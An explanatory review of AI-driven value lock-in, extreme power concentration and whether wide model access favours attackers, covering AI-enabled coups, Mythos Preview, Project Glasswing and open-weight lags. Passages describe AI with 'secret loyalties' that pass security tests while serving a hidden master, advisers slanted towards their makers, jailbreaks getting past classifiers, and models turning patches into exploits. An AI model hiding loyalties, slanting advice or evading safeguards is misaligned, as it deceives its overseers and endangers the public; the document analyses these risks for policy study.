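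Readers of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, made a related objection. One argued that people who fix their beliefs permanently will lose to people who can still adapt. Another expected that immortal rulers would have to keep learning to keep their position. Both are right about a competitive world, but a regime that was already dominant could forbid new ideas and technologies that might help its opponents, even if this made everyone poorer.

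Hanson also expects any power from Earth to meet rival alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last for ever. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens could end it, but a billion years is a thousand times longer than the million in the calculation above, and people living under a bad regime would care little whether it lasted that long or for ever.

### Moral agreement and the value of some stability

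Lock-in would be much less worrying if powerful people eventually came to see what is good and acted on it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts believed this would happen. If those readers are right, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that moral reflection would lead people to the same values. People already agree that health and wealth are good, but mainly because these are useful for almost any purpose. A society with as much of both as it wanted would still have to decide what to do with them. Someone who valued only pleasure might want a life of undifferentiated bliss, which someone who cared about satisfying people's preferences would consider a disaster. They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people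 who start together and walk ten metres in any direction are still close, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart.

Even if there are objective moral truths, people might not converge on them, because the truths might seem so strange that people would ignore them or avoid learning them. If no such truths exist, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to reach the same values. Past agreement may also have had causes that will not last. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation, but it had been under intense pressure from the American government.

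The prospect of moral convergence weakens one claim in *AGI and Lock-in*. If all open-minded institutions would eventually reach similar conclusions, only closed-minded ones could preserve a wide variety of values. But people fear those institutions most. A dictator can refuse to reflect and, as MacAskill notes, never has to defend an opinion against anyone who disagrees.

Some stability may also be good. Many people would welcome permanent basic human rights and a lasting ban on weapons that could destroy civilization. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution might use the same technology as a tyranny and still leave future people free to decide how to live.

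There can even be reasons to commit early. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares some agreements to insurance, which a homeowner has to buy before lightning strikes. Two countries that do not know which of them will lead in AI might both agree to share the benefits, but once one is clearly ahead, it has less reason to sign. The same tools could make bad promises permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a country could irrevocably commit to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt its own people.

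In his book, MacAskill accepts the paradox that people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. He imagines a "long reflection", in which humanity might spend centuries debating its values in safety before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any authority strong enough to protect such a debate, or to limit competition between nations, could itself impose its values on everyone. This objection is serious because a constitution that can change only by voting is safe only while nobody can corrupt the vote, and whoever controls the AI that counts the votes and enforces the result would be well placed to corrupt it.

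### Lock-in without a singleton

Schliesser argues that anyone who fears rigid values should think about institutions that prevent empire. MacAskill uses China's Hundred Schools of Thought as an example of open moral debate, but that period was also the Warring States period. Schliesser believes pluralism benefits from the absence of an empire, though he does not think it requires constant war.

Values can also become fixed in a divided world. Several countries could each use AGI to enforce their own constitution at home, and if none could conquer the others, all of those constitutions might last. The world would still contain different values, but people in each country would be no freer to change theirs than under a single dominant power. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a more gradual process without a ruler, in which feedback between people, AI and institutions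 narrows values.

Competition might also determine which values prevail. Hanson distinguishes a takeover from a process in which many competing groups evolve until the values that spread best are the most common. Nobody would have chosen those values, and they might be bad for almost everyone. Hanson accepts that competition could make values converge in the long run, but he expects them to converge much faster if a central authority regulates them.

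Space settlement is the clearest case. *AGI and Lock-in* counts it as a lock-in event if many independent groups set off for different parts of space and global coordination becomes permanently impossible. No group would rule the others, and they might hold very different values, but their inability to make decisions together would be permanent. If one settlement used its star's energy to torture digital minds, the rest might be unable to stop it.

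The original division of space could also last. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first can keep it. MacAskill points out that a "finders keepers" policy would favour whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour the richest. The owners could still trade, but everyone's share would depend heavily on a single decision, possibly made in a hurry.

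One reader of MacAskill's summary objected that no culture could stay the same across many stars, because messages travel no faster than light, which would make it hard for a central government to keep control. But Finnveden and colleagues argue that each group of settlers could carry its own protected copy of the original values and a rule for resolving later disagreements. If the settlers had solved the problem of value drift before they left, distance alone would not cause it.

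Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, worries more about settlers who leave with no common rules. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that if enough independent civilizations exist, one will eventually cause a catastrophe that destroys the whole galaxy, perhaps with self-replicating machines or a dangerous physics experiment. If each of a million independent star systems had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. With a billion such systems, it would be almost certain. This is the argument about many AI developers on a much larger scale, and both arguments depend on how independent the risks are. Stone's also assumes that such a catastrophe is physically possible, which Stone thinks is about 60% likely.

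A world with several powers might not stay divided long enough for any of this to happen. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone describes a company that mines asteroids to build solar panels around the Sun, then uses the energy to mine more. In Stone's model, a rival that started four years later would have to invest about $40 billion to catch up with a company that started with $500 million. Stone guesses there is about a 70% chance that competition on Earth settles the long-term future and a 30% chance that competition for the Sun's energy does, with almost nothing left to decide by the time anyone reaches other stars.

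Commenters were doubtful. One expected every power with the necessary technology to start at about the same time, since none could risk letting the others get ahead. Another compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith trying to build a modern battery factory. If they are right, several powers could still be competing when settling other stars becomes possible, and they would have to agree on any common rules before the first ships left.

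Countries might be able to fix their values permanently without creating a singleton. MacAskill suggests that they could build AI to enforce a treaty between them, with no government above them. But each country would need to verify that all of the others' military and police AI would obey the treaty, which would require people to understand the inside of an AI system well enough to be sure what it would do.

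## How likely a small group is to gain that much control

The case for permanent lock-in mostly assumes that somebody already dominates the world, which nobody ever has. Hadshar notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship, and mature ones almost never have coups. Anyone who expects AI to change this has to explain why the things that limited power in the past would stop working.

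### Why rulers have needed other people

A coup needs people to arrest the ministers, hold the television station and keep the electricity on afterwards, and any of them might refuse or warn the government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads some power through society.

Secrecy also gets harder as a plot grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each recruit has a 1% chance of informing on the others. A plot with ten recruits would have a 90% chance of staying secret, but one with 300 would have only a 5% chance. Plotters do not always need a whole army, and a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country, but they still had to persuade other forces not to intervene.

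Depending on people also weakens dictators because a general who can win wars can also lead a coup. Dictators therefore tend to appoint loyal but mediocre people, and then govern badly. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) describes two ways AI might help them. It could monitor subordinates more closely without relying on informants with their own interests, for example by detecting changes in a local official's spending or meetings. Or it could replace the subordinates altogether.

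Gunitsky illustrates the hazard with a fable by the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem. A robot king kills his ministers and family, then has himself extended throughout his capital so that nobody is left to betray him. When he falls asleep, his dreams conspire against him. Real rulers would similarly worry that AI might be misaligned and turn against them, and some may not dare to use it for a coup.

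### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI projects are the people most likely to use it for a coup.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Armed forces would normally be cautious about using fully autonomous weapons, but competition with a rival could lead them to adopt these weapons faster. A powerful leader could also insist that military AI put the leader's orders above the law. AI in the civil service could help an elected leader watch, censor and harass opponents until no effective opposition remained. After a coup, the new ruler could even do without the people who had helped.

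AI could also have a *secret loyalty*, meaning that it seems to serve the law and the public while working for somebody else, as a spy does. A whole AI workforce may derive from a few systems, so whoever compromises those few compromises the whole workforce. Davidson and colleagues consider leaders of AI projects the greatest danger here, especially if they have already replaced their researchers with AI. A chief executive could then tell the AI to build the loyalty into the next generation without anyone else knowing, and that generation could pass it on. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security test and still take part in a coup years later.

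The third danger is exclusive access. A few senior people with sole use of the most capable AI could apply it to strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons, and gain power until they could stage a coup. They would need a large lead over everyone else, but they would not have to wait for the army or the government to adopt their AI.

Several strong AI developers would protect against some of these dangers better than others. Exclusive access is impossible if five companies have equally good AI, and rivals have the skill to look for secret loyalties in one another's models. But competition does little to stop a president who openly demands obedience. If the army buys robots from five companies, the president can make the same demand of all five, and each has a reason to agree because it is competing for the contract. Preventing this requires rules about whom military AI may obey, and someone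 able to enforce them against the president.

A successful coup would also be only one step towards controlling the future. Even the most powerful government doesn't make all the important decisions today, so whoever seized one country would still have to deal with the others.

### Control without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could become just as concentrated while elections continue. In an interview with Qureshi, she said that checks and balances have evolved over centuries to work "at human speeds and human capability levels", and may not work on vast numbers of fast AI workers. A small group might shape what people know and believe until it was "de facto controlling the political decisions that matter".

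Wealth is one route to that much control. If a company or country had a monopoly on the best AI and kept growing faster than everyone else, it could eventually own more than 99% of the world's resources. But this would take a long time unless growth were extraordinarily fast. A company with 1% of the world's income has one dollar for every 99 that others have. To reverse that ratio and reach 99%, it would have to grow about 9,800 times relative to everyone else, which takes just over 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, the monopoly would have to last just over 13 years. A country that started with a quarter of the world's income would need about eight doublings.

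People who wanted to stop a small group from gaining power would first have to notice what it was doing, and AI could make that harder. The group might develop its best AI in secret, or events might move too fast for anyone without that AI to follow. AI advisers might slightly favour the companies that built them, either because somebody trained them to or because nobody checked for bias. A company could also lobby each member of Congress with personalised arguments, money and superhuman help with re-election. Hadshar calls this the least studied part of the problem, and it is unclear how easily AI could change politicians' minds.

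Hadshar combines these routes in an invented story. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates its own research, a few months before its competitors do. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges American AI development under a council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes, and the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and another company. The council's economic models predict collapse if the merger fails, voters' own AI advisers defend the merger, and the president drops the proposal. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could seize the council but don't need to.

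The story is a warning about mergers in particular, because the government creates the council to win a race and, in doing so, lets one company influence every decision. The story also depends on Apex staying so far ahead that no one else's AI can detect the bias in its advice. If a rival's model, or a free one only three months behind, could show that the economic forecasts were slanted, the president might win.

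Gradual disempowerment could produce similar conditions, but in Hadshar's version a few people end up in charge.

### Whether a short lead could become a large one

Most of these scenarios require one AI developer to get far ahead of the others, and so far none has, at least judging by their public models. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) agrees that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for a couple of years, and that their chatbots are fairly interchangeable. But Cotra argues that a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI does most AI research.

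Suppose that AI made research ten times as fast, and that one company reached this point three months before its nearest rival. By the time the rival's research sped up too, the company would have made 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace. Its lead would have grown from three months of ordinary progress to 30, even though the rival was still only three months behind on the calendar.

If research stays ten times as fast for both companies, the gap between them stops growing. It shrinks if progress slows as the leader runs out of easy discoveries or computing power. It keeps growing if each improvement makes the next one come faster, a feedback loop known as an *intelligence explosion*. Hadshar lists a weak feedback loop among the main reasons that power might stay distributed, because nobody could then keep a large lead.

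Cotra thinks that if the gap did become huge, police and armies would depend on the leading company's AI to protect them from everyone else's AI, and even from the company's own. If that AI secretly took orders from the chief executive, it would be as if foreign agents were running the government. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that might threaten the US military.

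Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) goes further and argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whom the AGI obeyed. If the AGI soon led to superintelligence, the project might quickly automate almost the entire economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The board might share its power, for instance by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to.

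Forethought argues only that this is possible, and describes the note as work in progress. It considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but says that whether one leads to a world government depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much the project can do without outside help. An army of robots needs factories, metal and electricity, and a project that has to buy these from others will have to reveal some of what it is doing. Other countries could also threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for chip-making, unless the project shared its model's weights.

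The best evidence against a runaway leader is how soon competitors make the same discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within months of each other, each using unreleased models. If only one had found them and kept them secret, it would have had the kind of capability that Davidson and colleagues fear. Weak security also helps followers, because a rival can end the leader's monopoly at once by stealing its model weights. Theft would therefore make domination by one company harder, even though it is usually discussed as a danger.

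This evidence comes from a period when people still directed most AI research. If AI takes over that work, the past few years may be a poor guide to how long a lead lasts. This is why Cotra is worried despite the close race. Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level as a remedy, but that would be hard to arrange, and a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe.

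### Whether governments would restrain the companies

Forethought argues that a private company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government starts with far more force. That government can see the company becoming too powerful and take control of it, or threaten to. A government's own AI project would face no such restraint from within the country.

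One of Cotra's readers thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company takeover. The executive branch might then decide which goals companies trained into their models and which models they could release. Forethought also expects the government to intervene if a private company builds AGI first, and warns that the result would be a national project set up in haste.

A dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic in early 2026 gave some indication of how such a contest might go. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to cut the company off from federal work. The department argued that the law and elected officials, not a supplier, should determine how the armed forces use what they buy. Anthropic replied that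 current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for how the dangers of concentrated power will appear in future.

The dispute supports the claim that governments can put pressure on AI companies, so it is evidence against a takeover by a company. It is less reassuring about a takeover by a government, because a private company chose to impose these limits on the state and can drop them whenever it likes. The limits also protect the public only if the government cannot buy the same service elsewhere. A sole supplier could stop the government by refusing, unless the government took the company over, but with five suppliers the government needs only one to agree.

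A government can also have the power to restrain companies and not use it. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch, as did President Trump. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the right to receive reports or impose sanctions. A few days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator in mid-2026.

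Görgen is a critic of the arrangement, but the missing powers matter for Forethought's argument, which relies on the government noticing a company's dangerous lead in time. If officials learn what happens inside an AI company mainly from its executives, they may not see such a lead until the company is strong enough to resist them. A company could also avoid intervention by working closely with the president, who might prefer a powerful ally to a regulated industry.

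### Estimates of the risk

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong linked from Forethought's newsletter, gives the most detailed estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved.

A reader who doubts those assumptions would put this risk lower. For example, someone who thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 60% chance of being solved if it does, would put the risk at about 11% (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23). Much of the remaining probability covers worlds where people lose control to misaligned AI, so the lower number is no reason to feel safer overall.

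Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. nonplus considers two routes most likely: an autocratic state gains the lead in AI over democratic countries, or an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. nonplus gives the same reason as Forethought for this lower figure, that a company has to get past its own government.

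nonplus arrived at these numbers by mixing gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives them wide ranges. Breaking a guess into parts doesn't make it a measurement, but it lets readers see which part they disagree with. To take invented inputs for a company takeover, suppose there is a 40% chance that one company gets far enough ahead, a 40% chance that its government then fails to stop it, and a 50% chance that its leaders try to take control. Multiplying these gives 8%. If better oversight halved the government's chance of failing, the total would fall to 4%. A reader who thought that nobody would get far enough ahead could dismiss the route however weak the government was.

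Experts also rated concentrated power among the most serious dangers of AI in a survey that asked a much broader question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their answers. On average, the experts put the chance that "power centralization" would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18% (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) if organisations and governments took no new precautions. About 24% chose it as one of their three greatest concerns, second to weapons and cyberattacks, at 27%.

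The 18% does not support the 23%, because it covers a much wider range of outcomes. Saeri and colleagues defined power centralization as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, which leads to greater inequality. They counted harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or caused democracy to collapse worldwide. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. An expert could expect AI to cause that much economic damage by 2030 and still think it almost impossible for 25 people to control the future.

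The survey is more informative about how hard the problem would be to fix. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for power centralization fell by about two-fifths, from 18% to 11%, while their estimate for the dangers of competition between AI developers fell by more than half, from 17% to 7%. One participant called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often those best placed to profit from it. However, different experts may have imagined different precautions, since Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description brief.

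The LessWrong post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* is far more pessimistic, and puts the chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy at more than 50%. It includes a simulation in which the time to intervene runs out around 2027, though its author expects the simulation to be wrong in specific ways.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
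| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future, if superintelligence arrives and alignment is solved | Superintelligence this century | About 23% |
| nonplus | The same, by routes that involve only an AI company's leader | Superintelligence this century | About 8% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from power centralization, with no new precautions | 2025 to 2030 | 18% |
| Saeri and colleagues | The same, with practical precautions | 2025 to 2030 | 11% |
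| *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* | Stable autocracy as the default result of current trends | Open-ended | More than 50% |

These figures can't be checked against past cases, because nobody has yet used AI to take over a major country. They are still a reason to treat the danger as more than remote, since even a 5% chance of a small group gaining permanent control would justify expensive precautions.

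nonplus's breakdown is more useful for choosing those precautions than the total is, because the two largest routes call for opposite policies. Merging the West's AI projects might help the democracies stay ahead of an autocracy. But it would also leave a president with only one company to win over, and no rival company to expose the arrangement. More government oversight involves a similar exchange, since Hadshar notes that it could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. If a merger cut the risk from a foreign autocracy by three percentage points and raised the risk from a president and a company by four, it would do more harm than good. If the numbers were the other way round, it would do more good than harm, and estimates based on gut feeling cannot distinguish between the two.

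## Whether wide access helps attackers more than defenders

Whether wide access to capable AI helps attackers more than defenders depends on the kind of attack and how quickly defenders can act.

### What decides the balance

AI gives one side an advantage when it lowers that side's costs more than the other's. A bank already pays experts to look for weaknesses in its software, so AI that does the same job saves it money. A criminal who could never afford such experts gains a new ability. But the bank can buy far more computing power than the criminal, and it can search its own source code.

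The balance also depends on how often each side has to succeed. Suppose a program has 30 serious flaws, and its maintainers have a 95% chance of finding each one. They have a 79% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰), which may be all an attacker needs to get in. Once inside a network, however, the intruder has to move from machine to machine without setting off an alarm. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of 32 steps, only 19% of attacks would reach the end unnoticed (0.95³²). A company that watches its network closely can therefore survive some flaws in its software.

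Speed matters most when both sides have the same AI. If defenders use a model first and fix the flaws it finds, attackers who later run that model on the fixed code will find much less. Even a few months' head start could be valuable if defenders use it and people install the fixes.

Software suits this strategy well because a company can sometimes write a repair in hours and send it to millions of computers overnight. Defences against disease take longer. British regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19 in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. Factories then had to make the doses, and clinics had to give them.

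| | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Main defences | Repairing flaws, watching networks | Vaccines, treatments, clean air |
| Time to respond to a new threat | Hours to months, plus any delay in installing the repair | Often months or years for a new vaccine |
| What one successful attack can do | Damage every computer with the same flaw | Start an outbreak that spreads from person to person |
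| What an attacker needs besides AI | A computer and access to a target | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |

Biological attacks require laboratory work, which provides some protection that software lacks. But if AI helped more people past that obstacle, defenders could not catch up by sending out an update. Even if wide access is safe in cybersecurity, that is therefore weak evidence that it is safe in biology.

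### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times.

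Anthropic expected that other developers would soon have similar models and that not all of them would be careful. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws in that software first. Project Glasswing began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join.

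IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes "differential access", which means giving a capability to some people and withholding it from others. Unlike keeping the model secret, this is meant to slow attackers without slowing the defenders who protect the most people.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

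The simulated network had no staff or security software looking for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one.

### How big the advance was

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos’ cyber capabilities, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

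The evidence of a large advance in exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them about exploitation, and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some people who thought the two models were equal had seen results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

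It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given defenders a lot of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

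Epoch AI concluded that previous models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Those improvements still save experts a lot of time. Epoch AI expected that if everyone had such a model, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

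The difference between finding flaws and exploiting them strengthens the case for restricting the model. Attackers have to exploit a flaw, while defenders can often repair it without knowing how to exploit it, although a working exploit helps to confirm that the flaw is real. A model that improves mainly at exploitation therefore probably helps attackers more, at least until defenders have repaired the flaws that older models can find.

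The curl result is also good news for defenders. Several other AI tools had already searched curl, and the new model found little that they had missed. If the same is true of other software, thorough searching could leave attackers with few flaws to find. However, most software has been checked much less than curl, and programmers keep adding new code.

### A general release with safeguards

On 9 June, two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It used the same underlying model as the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 but had stronger safeguards. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, checked users' requests. If a request seemed to concern cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, a weaker model answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of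 sessions.

People can sometimes trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, which is called a *jailbreak*. A universal jailbreak unlocks many kinds of harmful abilities at once. Outside testers found none in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent them all, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they did much harm.

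The biology safeguards were especially broad, and the weaker model handled most requests about biology and chemistry. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised AI at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic planned to give selected researchers fuller access, but in the meantime other biologists lost some of the new model's benefit.

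On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

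The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also interrupted harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's demonstration. If so, the order did little to keep that ability from attackers, who could have used other models.

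### What each side takes from the case

Supporters of restricted access can point out that Glasswing was possible only because Anthropic controlled every copy and could choose who used the model first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, argues that delaying wider access gave trusted defenders a head start before attackers had anything similar.

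People who favour wide access can reply that the head start went mainly to organisations Anthropic chose. A small company or a hospital might benefit when Microsoft fixed Windows, but it could not use Mythos Preview to search its own unusual software for flaws. In October, Anthropic partly addressed this by letting security professionals apply for three levels of access. Defenders in other countries also lost access when a foreign government issued the June order.

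The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

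Because a software fix is easy to share, one good defender can protect millions of people, but only those who install it. Organisations with security staff may gain more from open models than they lose. An organisation that takes months to update its computers may face better-equipped attackers and gain almost nothing.

The case supports wide access to a hosted model much more strongly than publishing the weights, because Fable 5 gave the public most of the model's abilities and defenders could apply for more. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as proof of safety. The open-weight models of that time were much weaker than those available to download by late 2026.

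### How long defenders have

Defenders' head start ends when attackers can download a model of similar ability, so its length depends on how far open-weight models trail the leaders. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least as high a score to the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the closed model it matched. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

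The gap therefore grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better model, and then it suddenly shrinks. The gap at release also varies. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. Defenders should expect a gap of two to six months and be ready for the shorter end.

Other measures suggest a longer gap, especially in cybersecurity:

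| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

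General tests may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This may be because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

Specialised tests are more relevant to cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. In most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and an estimated $1.19 with a weaker open model from DeepSeek.

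A strong general model can still be poor at hacking. Raschka found Kimi K3 only 95 days behind when its weights came out, but a joint British and American government test found it well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found K3's successor about equal to Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected defenders on 9 June, and anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so defenders had a head start of 148 days at that level of ability.

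It is harder to say when the head start from Mythos Preview ended. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, was also good at building complete cyberattacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. Epoch AI's figures in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* suggest GLM-5.3 was further behind. If that lag is counted back from August, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On either account, defenders had a head start of at least four months.

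Four months is enough to find thousands of flaws, but may not be enough to repair them everywhere. Repairs can even help attackers, because anyone can study a published code change and work out what flaw it fixes. Attackers can then exploit that flaw until users receive the update. Security experts call this period the *patch gap*.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. The model used published security fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions before Mozilla had delivered those fixes to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from a person who merely opened a malicious web page.

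Withholding the most capable model would not have prevented this, because an open-weight model was good enough once the repairs were public. A programme like Glasswing could make the problem worse for a while, since finding thousands of flaws leads to thousands of published repairs. Software companies can reduce the danger by delivering repairs sooner after publishing them. That may be a better use of the next few months than searching for more flaws.

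### Training spread over many sites

Limits on who may build capable AI depend partly on being able to find the computers used to train it. Training a leading model has usually required a huge data centre full of closely connected chips, which is hard to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines what would happen if developers no longer needed to keep those chips in one place.

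In *distributed* training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as Google and OpenAI have already done. In *decentralised* training, many people contribute computers and nobody is in overall charge.

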